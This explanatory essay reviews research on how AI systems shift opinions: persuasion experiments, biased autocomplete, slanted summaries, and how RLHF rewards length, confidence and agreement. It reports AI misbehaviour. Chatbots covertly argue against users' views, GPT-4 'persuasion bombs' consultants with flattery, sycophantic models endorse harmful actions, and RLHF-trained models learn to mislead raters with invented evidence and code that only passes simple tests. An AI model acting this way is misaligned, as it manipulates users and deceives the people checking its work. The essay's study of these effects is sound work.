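Most of the AI's effect had disappeared, but the remainder was still statistically significant, as was the AI's 1.5-point lead over human persuaders. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

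At the follow-up, the AI had kept about a seventh of its original effect, compared with about a twentieth for the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as evidence against shallow processing. The AI's long, instant messages may have left people little chance to question each claim or think of a reply. If that had led people to accept the claims without much thought, the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders. The researchers also argue that people who had been inattentive, or had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, would be unlikely to show any effect months later.

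The second argument is stronger than the first, because politeness can hardly explain an effect that survives for months. But the confidence intervals in the table are too wide to compare how quickly the effects faded. The AI may have kept anywhere from 3% to 26% of its effect, and the human persuaders anywhere from none to 26%. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up. The comparison assumes that people thought more carefully when talking with a human persuader, which nobody measured directly. If people went by the number of claims in both kinds of conversation, both effects would fade in the same way.

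A fading effect doesn't prove that people thought shallowly, either. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. Someone who weighed the evidence properly could later hear good arguments from the other side and change her mind again.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary the number of claims and their relevance separately. Researchers could collect true statements about one policy. Some would bear on whether the policy works, such as results from places that have tried it. Others would be on the same topic but give no reason for or against the policy, such as the year the responsible agency opened. Independent judges would sort the statements by whether they give such a reason, without seeing how persuasive they were. This would avoid O'Keefe's objection to how the classic experiments chose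 their "strong" arguments.

An AI would then present these statements in conversation to four randomly assigned groups:

- The first group gets 12 relevant facts.
- The second gets the same 12 relevant facts and 24 irrelevant ones.
- The third gets 36 relevant facts.
- The fourth gets 12 relevant facts chosen to suit each listener, based on what persuaded similar people in an earlier round.

The replies would have the same length and speed in every group, with small talk added to those containing fewer facts. The table shows what each explanation predicts relative to the first group.

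| Explanation | 24 irrelevant facts added | 24 relevant facts added | 12 facts chosen to suit the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim adds a little | No gain | Gain | Less gain than from 36 facts |
| A longer list is more likely to suit the listener | No gain | Gain | About as much gain as from 36 facts |
| The number of claims is a cue | Gain | The same gain | No gain |

The key comparison is between the second and third groups. If irrelevant facts persuade people as well as relevant ones do, people are counting the facts. If irrelevant facts add nothing, or even put people off, as weak arguments did with the involved students, people are weighing them. A result in between would suggest that some people count and others weigh, or that most people do a little of both. The fourth group's result is harder to interpret, because a poor one could also mean the researchers had failed to predict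 what would suit each listener.

The experiment would be feasible. Suppose that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points among people who started with the same opinion. Researchers would then need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups. Four groups of that size would total about 6,300 people, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to test the AI against human persuaders.

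## Can an AI shift opinions through wording alone, without arguing?

In those conversations, the AI argued openly about a disputed issue. People also use AI for tasks that involve no argument, such as finishing a sentence, shortening a long review or explaining a 1919 strike. The AI can still favour one side in what it writes, either because someone instructed it to or because its training left it with a slant.

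Equivalence framing would be the cleanest test of wording alone. The disease problem does not depend on who writes it, so an AI that always counted deaths instead of survivors would probably change some people's choices. But in the main experiments on AI writing assistants and summaries, the AI's text gave people different facts or reasons as well as different wording. These experiments are therefore closer to emphasis framing, and part of any shift may be a reasonable response to what people read.

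### Suggestions that appear as people write

Autocomplete tools offer to finish a sentence that the user has begun. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch had more than 1,500 people write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that those who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

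*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. A control group wrote without help. Another group used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group saw a static list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

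People who used the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5. Half a point is an eighth of that range, or 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People's policy opinions moved about as much after a conversation with an openly persuasive AI, although the topics differ.

The suggestions also contained arguments. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the AI suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer who hadn't thought of that argument might be right to change her mind a little, so the half-point shift can't be attributed to wording alone.

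The static list is more useful for finding overpersuasion. Under Bayes' rule, an argument should have the same effect whether it appears in a list or at the end of the writer's own sentence, but the autocomplete tool shifted opinions more than the list did. At least some of the difference could come from how the arguments reached the writer, which is an irrelevant cue.

The difference could have other causes. People may have skimmed the list, whereas suggestions that keep appearing where they are typing are hard to overlook, so the autocomplete group may have taken in more of the arguments. Autocomplete also normally predicts likely words, so writers may have taken the suggestions as a sign of what most people would say. That inference would have been wrong in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the slant.

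### Why writing might change the writer

Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, but listed three candidates. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing while believing another. A participant who has just written that tests are fair may adjust her stated opinion to match her essay. The second is self-perception, in which she reads her own essay as evidence of what she thinks. The third is biased scanning, in which the suggestions bring favourable considerations to mind and she answers the survey while they are fresh. Zaller explains how people answer polls in a similar way.

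About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of the words it suggested, and their opinions shifted too. Of the three explanations, biased scanning fits this result best, because it requires people to read the suggestions but not to use them. The other two could still be right if the suggestions influenced what these people wrote themselves.

The result for this 30% is weaker evidence than the main comparison, however, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the tool but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Comparing those who refused with the whole control group would understate the tool's effect on them if they were mostly opponents of testing, and exaggerate it if they were mostly supporters who already knew what they wanted to write.

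The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4, a more advanced model, and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not move. The effect therefore extends beyond the topic of school tests and occurs in both political directions.

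### Unawareness and failed warnings

Most people exposed to the biased suggestions did not notice the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

These answers are weaker evidence of hidden influence than they look, because someone convinced by a good argument will also call it reasonable afterwards. But calling the suggestions "balanced" is a mistake, since they all took one side. The mistake matters because a reader who thinks she has seen both sides will give too much weight to the absence of objections.

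In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

A warning should certainly have had some effect if people had been treating the number or confidence of the suggestions as evidence. The content of an argument is different. If the Eighth Amendment does forbid the death penalty, it does so even when a biased tool brings it up. So the failed warnings could mean that people couldn't undo an influence they now knew about, or that they examined the arguments and still found them good. (Other warnings have reduced persuasion in openly political chats.)

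Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing an election's outcome takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That number is realistic for a close race. Donald Trump won the state by about 44,000 votes in 2016, so about 22,000 voters switching sides would have changed the result there. But the experiments measured opinions on issues just after people had written about them, not votes.

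### Accurate histories with a slant

A person who asks an AI about the past may not expect an opinion. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested how such answers affect the views of 1,912 Americans. Participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

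The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of summary. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read a default GPT-4o summary, written with instructions only to act as "a historian and teacher". The other two groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had given a liberal or conservative slant by supplying the model with a set of political opinions from survey data. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curricula to advance social justice. The table shows their average opinion on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

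| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made opinions more liberal by the equivalent of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Opinions differed by nearly eight points between readers of the two slanted versions. This difference better measures how far framing can move readers, because both versions came from the same model and described the same events.

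Accurate summaries of the same event can include different facts. One account of the Seattle strike might dwell on the kitchens that strikers set up to feed the city, and another on the mayor's claim that they were attempting a revolution. A reader whose opinion depends on which account she reads is responding to more than wording. Still, a single strike more than a century ago is weak evidence about whether strikes are appropriate today, whichever facts a summary includes.

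The evidence that the default summaries had an effect is fragile. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval around d = 0.14 would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. That alone would not be surprising, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in all of them together.

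The deliberately liberal summaries had a clearer effect, which was similar across groups: 0.21 points among liberals, 0.18 among moderates and 0.19 among conservatives. This resembles the parallel updating that Coppock found in response to persuasive information. The conservative summaries significantly affected only conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that instructing the model to write from a conservative viewpoint may have conflicted with its own leanings and produced less effective text.

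Calling the default summaries biased requires a baseline, and Wikipedia is only one possible choice. Average opinions would have differed in the same way if GPT-4o had been neutral and Wikipedia had leaned conservative. Shu and colleagues have further evidence for a liberal slant, since GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. Their experiment covered only one model, and others may lean differently.

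### When a model only informs

Another experiment suggests that ordinary, informational use is less worrying. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models told to argue for a side with models that discussed the topic naturally. Averaged over the conditions, talking with a model made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to take the model's side. Almost all of this effect came from the models told to argue, and models that merely informed people had no significant effect.

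Studies often find no effect only because they were too small to detect one. Here, the researchers had decided in advance how large an effect would matter, and the confidence interval for the informational models excluded an effect that large. A smaller effect, like that of GPT-4o's default histories, could still exist.

Small effects might add up if people consult a chatbot every day. A press release on the history experiment, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, includes the remark that the effects "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how much of each shift is left when the next one comes. If every summary moves an opinion by the same amount, and the same share of the total shift survives until the next summary, the total approaches a limit:

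total shift = shift per summary / (1 − share that survives)

If each summary moves a reader by 2.5 points and half of the accumulated effect remains by the next one, the total levels off at 5 points. It levels off at 25 points if 90% remains, and at less than 3 if only 10% does. In the levers study, around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of slanted summaries faded at the same rate, one a month would move a reader by about four points in the long run.

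Even the formula probably overstates how much the effects compound, because it assumes that all the summaries bear on the same opinion and that the tenth moves a reader as much as the first. If the later ones mostly repeat facts she already knows, they should move her less, unless the repetition makes those facts more believable.

### Shorter reviews

Summaries of product reviews are a simpler test because researchers can compare each summary with its original. Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (2025), asked people whether they would buy a product after reading either a review or an AI summary of it. 84% said they would after reading the summary, compared with 52% after reading the original.

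The gap is 32 percentage points, though people have repeated this result as "32% more likely to buy". In relative terms, a purchase was about 62% more likely after the summary than after the review (84 divided by 52 is 1.62). The figure is also imprecise because the experiment had only 70 participants. If half of them had judged one product from the review and half from the summary, the margin of error would have been about 20 points in either direction.

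A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose examples in which the summary had strongly reframed the review, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary. To estimate how often models reframe a text, they used a benchmark that classifies the tone of the original and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counts how often the two differ. In the final version of the paper, the tone changed in about 26% of cases. If each of those changes had raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had made no difference, the average gain would have been about eight points.

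The changes may not always favour the product. An early version of the paper found that most of them turned positive reviews into neutral summaries, which should make people *less* keen to buy. The purchase experiment in the final version pointed the other way, and a separate study of hotel reviews found that AI summaries inflated guests' opinions. The direction of the change may well depend on the model, the instructions and the kind of review, so we can't yet say that AI summaries generally make things sound better.

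A change of tone is also a poor measure of wording alone, because leaving out facts can change the tone too. Suppose a customer praises a pair of headphones for their sound but complains that the battery died within a month. A summary that omits the complaint is more positive than the review, but it also lacks the fact a buyer most needs. Someone who buys the headphones after reading it has reasoned sensibly from incomplete evidence. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep both points in every summary and vary only the phrasing.

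### Posts that a model "improves"

People also ask AI to polish their writing. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute gave models online posts to "improve" and measured how the rewriting shifted the posts. They then used a simulation to explore how such shifts could spread as people read each other's posts. Only the measurements are observations of what the models did.

An AI can change the position a post expresses without changing anyone's opinion. The author may reject the new version, or accept it for its grammar without noticing that its position has changed. The Cornell experiments suggest that accepting it might also shift her own opinion, but people in those experiments wrote with the tool sentence by sentence. Approving a finished text takes less involvement and might affect her less.

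The effect on readers depends on further assumptions. Suppose that rewriting moves a post by five points on a scale from 0 to 100, that authors publish a fifth of their posts in rewritten form, and that readers move by a tenth of any shift in what they read. The average reader would then move by 0.1 points (5 × 0.2 × 0.1). If readers adopted the whole shift, the average would be one point. Researchers can use a simulation to find which of these assumptions matters most, but not to test whether they are true.

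### Eight weeks with a stealth persuader

Unlike these studies, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) followed people through weeks of ordinary AI use, in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. Kalla randomly assigned them to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

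Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The estimated effect of the stealth chatbot is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of final attitudes would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's initial views would reduce it. Even the top of the resulting range, about 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

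The stealth chatbot probably had a small effect because it had few opportunities to argue. It could do so only when a user brought up economic policy, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning it. Firmly held opinions don't explain the small effect, because a single overt conversation moved people from the same pool considerably.

The average for a whole group therefore combines two things:

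average effect = share of people who raise the topic × effect on those people

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could arise if a tenth of the users raised the policy and their attitudes moved by 0.34, or if everyone raised it and each person barely moved. In the first case, covert arguments would work about as well as overt ones on the few people who encountered them, and in the second they would hardly work at all. The effect on public opinion over those eight weeks would be the same, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what would happen with a topic that people discuss every day.

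The writing and history experiments gave people no chance to avoid the topic. They also differed from Kalla's in several other ways.

| | Biased autocomplete | Slanted histories | Stealth chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topic? | The researchers | The researchers | The user, if it came up at all |
| Who wrote the text? | The participant, with AI suggestions | The AI | The AI, in reply to the user |
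| What did the text contain? | Arguments for one side | Accurate facts with a slant | Arguments against the user's view |
| How long was the exposure? | One essay | Two summaries | Up to eight weeks |

Timing probably widens the gap. The autocomplete and history experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read or written the text. In Kalla's experiment, some of the chatbot's arguments could have been weeks old by the end, whereas the overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use. Since persuasion usually fades, an argument from the second week would have influenced the final answer less than the same argument on the last day.

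An AI's words may also have more influence when people use them to state their own opinions, as a writer does when she accepts an autocomplete suggestion. A chatbot user knows the reply is the machine's and can disagree with it or ignore it. Autocomplete shifted opinions more than a static list did, which is some evidence for this, but the experiments can't separate the effect of writing from that of paying closer attention to the arguments.

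The results are therefore compatible. The laboratory experiments estimate the effect when everyone encounters slanted text about a particular issue, while the field experiment's estimate also reflects how rarely people may encounter such text. The results would conflict only if the half-point shift from one essay applied to all AI use, or accumulated every time a person opened a chatbot.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about general-purpose chatbots and topics that seldom come up, but it applies less well to a student who asks for help with an essay on the death penalty, or a voter who asks for a summary of two candidates' tax plans. They chose the disputed topic themselves, so a slanted tool has a chance to influence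 them every time. The field experiment didn't test how much such a tool would change their opinions over eight weeks, and the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects.

The stealth chatbot also argued, so Kalla's experiment does not directly test wording alone. Its covert arguments had little effect when the subject came up only by chance, so word choice alone would probably have had even less on the same occasions. A company could try to increase the effect by having its chatbot bring up the policy more often, but users would then be more likely to notice what it was doing.

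## Does an AI's manner sway its users, and does training reward that manner?

A chatbot has a manner even when nobody has told it to persuade. Its answers can be long or short, confident or hesitant, warm or curt, and none of these qualities makes a wrong answer correct. Developers also train AI systems on people's ratings, so if raters overvalue some aspect of manner, training can make the system answer that way to every user.

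### Longer and surer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues changed how a model explained its answers but not the answers. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

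In the main experiment, the explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing. The model also said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People trusted an answer more when it sounded surer or had a longer explanation, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they rated the correct one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by chance. With the models' ordinary explanations, people already overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so any further trust was probably unjustified.

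The response to stated confidence is easier to defend. A person who says "I'm sure" is usually right more often than one who hesitates, and listeners sensibly rely on this. In the experiment, however, the models expressed whatever level of confidence the researchers had asked for, so it was no guide to whether they were right. The probability a model assigns internally to its answer would be more informative, since it is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. On the test above, these probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 60%.

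People don't always miss more errors in longer answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers by GPT-5. The researchers had planted false conclusions in seven of them. The estimated chance of catching a false conclusion was 54% in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. However, each question had an answer of only one length, so each length included only two or three false conclusions on average. Those in the medium-length answers may just have been easier to spot.

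Explanations can also make people surer of their own judgment without improving it much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the sources offer weak support.

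### Does a persuasive style add anything?

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested style more directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge, from a short profile, whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length. Participants learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions.

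People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. Persuasive explanations raised reliance no more than neutral ones, and extreme explanations seemed to raise it slightly less, perhaps because people found them overblown. None of the explanations made decisions more accurate. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

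The experiment is therefore evidence that the presence of an explanation can sway people, but not that forceful wording can. Other features of style may affect trust without affecting what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent experiments that varied the emotional language or apparent personality of chatbots asking for charitable donations. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not consistently change.

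### A wrong adviser that people keep believing

If an AI's manner can win users' trust, experience might correct that trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one.

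When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed a previously helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants could rely little on their own knowledge, because the questions were so hard that students in a pilot test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

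A conversation also persuaded people substantially more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. The conversation included arguments, so the difference can't be attributed to style alone. Flattery was the strategy most closely correlated with successful persuasion, but it may not have caused it, because an adviser may find more to praise in someone who is already starting to agree.

### Why people argue back less

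A chatbot can also gain influence because people resist it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

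People who thought their partner was an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine. When people do argue, they think of more reasons for what they already believe.

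Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people the AI could change its mind, and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

Part of this pattern appeared in an earlier debate experiment. Reason reports that participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. But participants had guessed what their opponent was, and some may have concluded that a machine wrote an argument because it impressed them. Tomaino's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided what each person was told.

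Zakary Tormala and a colleague found that people are more receptive to messages that oppose their views when told the messages come from AI, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (summarised in Stanford University (2025)). Such trust could be a competing explanation for AI's advantage, but the advantage should then have persisted in Tomaino's one-way messages, and it did not.

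Arguing back less isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who defends her original view against every point may change her mind too little. Nobody can say which group ended up closer to the truth about the best time to exercise. The experiments do show that two people who read equally persuasive replies can respond differently because of what they believe about the writer.

### When consultants pushed back

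People who challenge an AI may get more persuasion in return. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

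GPT-4 responded to doubt with what the researchers call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first expressed doubt, it tended to supply more statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport.

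The study describes the model's behaviour more than its effect on users. To measure the effect of the escalation, researchers would need to compare how much recommendations improved among consultants who received it and among those whose challenges got a plain reply. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that a model asked to justify its work will naturally defend it. The model, GPT-4, also dates from 2023. The number of participants is unclear too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244, and the figure of 72 may cover only the consultants who tried to check the model's answers.

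Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models in everyday conversations and found that the models used persuasion unprompted in virtually all of the conversations. But they relied mostly on logical arguments and numbers, which are often what a person asking for advice wants. Like the consultant study, the audit measured the models' behavior, not its effect on users.

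### How ratings become habits

Developers commonly train chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form it has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. They train a reward model on these choices, so that its scores predict which answer raters will prefer.
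3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its earlier behaviour.

The usual formula linking scores to choices is:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In an invented example, two answers are equally correct, but one is longer and raters choose it 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts this perfectly must score the longer answer higher by:

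ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.405

Before training, the chatbot writes the two answers equally often. In the standard mathematical version of step 3, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.405 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of the longer answer | How often the chatbot writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | about 58 | 98% |

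With a weak penalty, training turns a modest preference for long answers into a chatbot that almost always gives them. The chatbot has learned nothing about correctness, because both answers were correct. If the 60% means that 60% of users like long answers and the rest like short ones, then 40% of users now almost never get the kind they prefer.

Length can even outweigh correctness in a reward model's score. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 70% of the time, which makes correctness worth 0.847 on the same scale. If the reward model adds 0.405 each time an answer's length doubles, a wrong answer eight times as long gains about 1.22 and scores higher than the correct one. Real raters would probably lose patience with such a long answer, but a reward model trained on few such answers may not predict that.

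### What raters and reward models prefer

The 60% in the example is close to what researchers have found. In *A Long Way to Go*, Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that, in three sets of preference data, always choosing the longer answer matched the recorded preference roughly 55% to 65% of the time. When they trained models with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the apparent improvement from ordinary training. But they measured that improvement with an AI grader, and such graders often favour long answers too.

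On LMArena, ordinary users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 2024 its researchers introduced style control, a statistical adjustment for each answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. Length affected votes far more than formatting did, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. A one-standard-deviation advantage in relative length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena made style control the default in 2025.

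In the same year, Meta showed that a developer can gain by catering to voters. It submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, whose answers were often long and full of emojis. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. The two versions may also have differed in quality, so the gap may not be due to style alone.

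Raters can also mistake assertiveness for accuracy. Tom Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers than careful checking revealed. Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

A reward model can exaggerate a preference that people barely have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed in length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and AI graders favoured the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their preferences often differed from people's. In the training data, these features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices on average (−0.12), but a positive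 one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). So something in how the reward models learned must have added to the raters' bias.

### Agreeing with the user

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic. The assistants often gave in when users questioned their answers, and one early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In the human preference data the researchers studied, an answer's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

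This seems to contradict the consultant study, in which GPT-4 kept to its answers when challenged. But the tasks were different, and a model can replace a one-word answer more easily than a long business analysis. GPT-4 also apologised to the consultants and praised them, so its tone could be agreeable even when it didn't change its answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It later said that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests with a small share of users before the launch had looked good, as one would expect if users like being agreed with.

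Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. Among about 2,400 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and preferred it.

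In a University of Michigan experiment, described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 Americans considered a personal dilemma with no right answer. Agreement from an AI made them more confident in their choice. Disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them see the AI as more machine-like and left them less interested in using it again for similar conversations. If users like these rated the replies, training would favour agreement even though it had taught them nothing.

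This result is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's, in which people were quite open to an AI that opposed them. Tomaino's participants had a conversation about exercise, while the Michigan participants got a single response about a family, a partner or friends. People may defend choices about those close to them more firmly than choices about exercise.

### Learning to convince the raters

Training can also teach a model to make wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages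 and 18 points for the programs.

Nobody had told the models to deceive. On the passages, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Some programs they wrote passed the simple tests people tended to run but failed in general. These tactics change the content of an answer as well as its manner, so a reader who ignored style could still be misled. The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time would have caught more of the errors.

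Kaiqu Liang and colleagues followed this up in 2025 by changing when raters give their verdict. Someone who asks a shopping assistant whether a television has a certain feature may be happy with a confident yes until she unpacks the television and finds the feature missing. In *RLHS*, raters judge advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. People who used models trained this way achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied than people who used models trained on immediate ratings. The simulated outcomes worked like the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people stopped following a bad adviser once they could see its mistakes.

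Political persuasion is a special case because developers deliberately reward models for changing opinions. In the levers study, this made open models less accurate.

### When the grader is an AI

Developers often replace human raters with AI systems, which are cheaper and faster, but this does not remove the problem. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers containing lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Better graders thus resist crude padding, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that subtler preferences persisted in 2025.

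Human raters have different tastes, which may partly cancel out, but a single AI grader can score millions of answers with the same bias. If developers use its scores for both training and evaluation, the chatbot will seem to improve as its answers come to match that bias.

### Length and confidence can be good signs

One objection is that good answers are often longer because they explain more, and that competent speakers are often more confident. LMArena's style control can't separate votes for length from votes for thoroughness, so it may penalise models for being helpful. Similarly, agreement isn't always sycophantic, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right.

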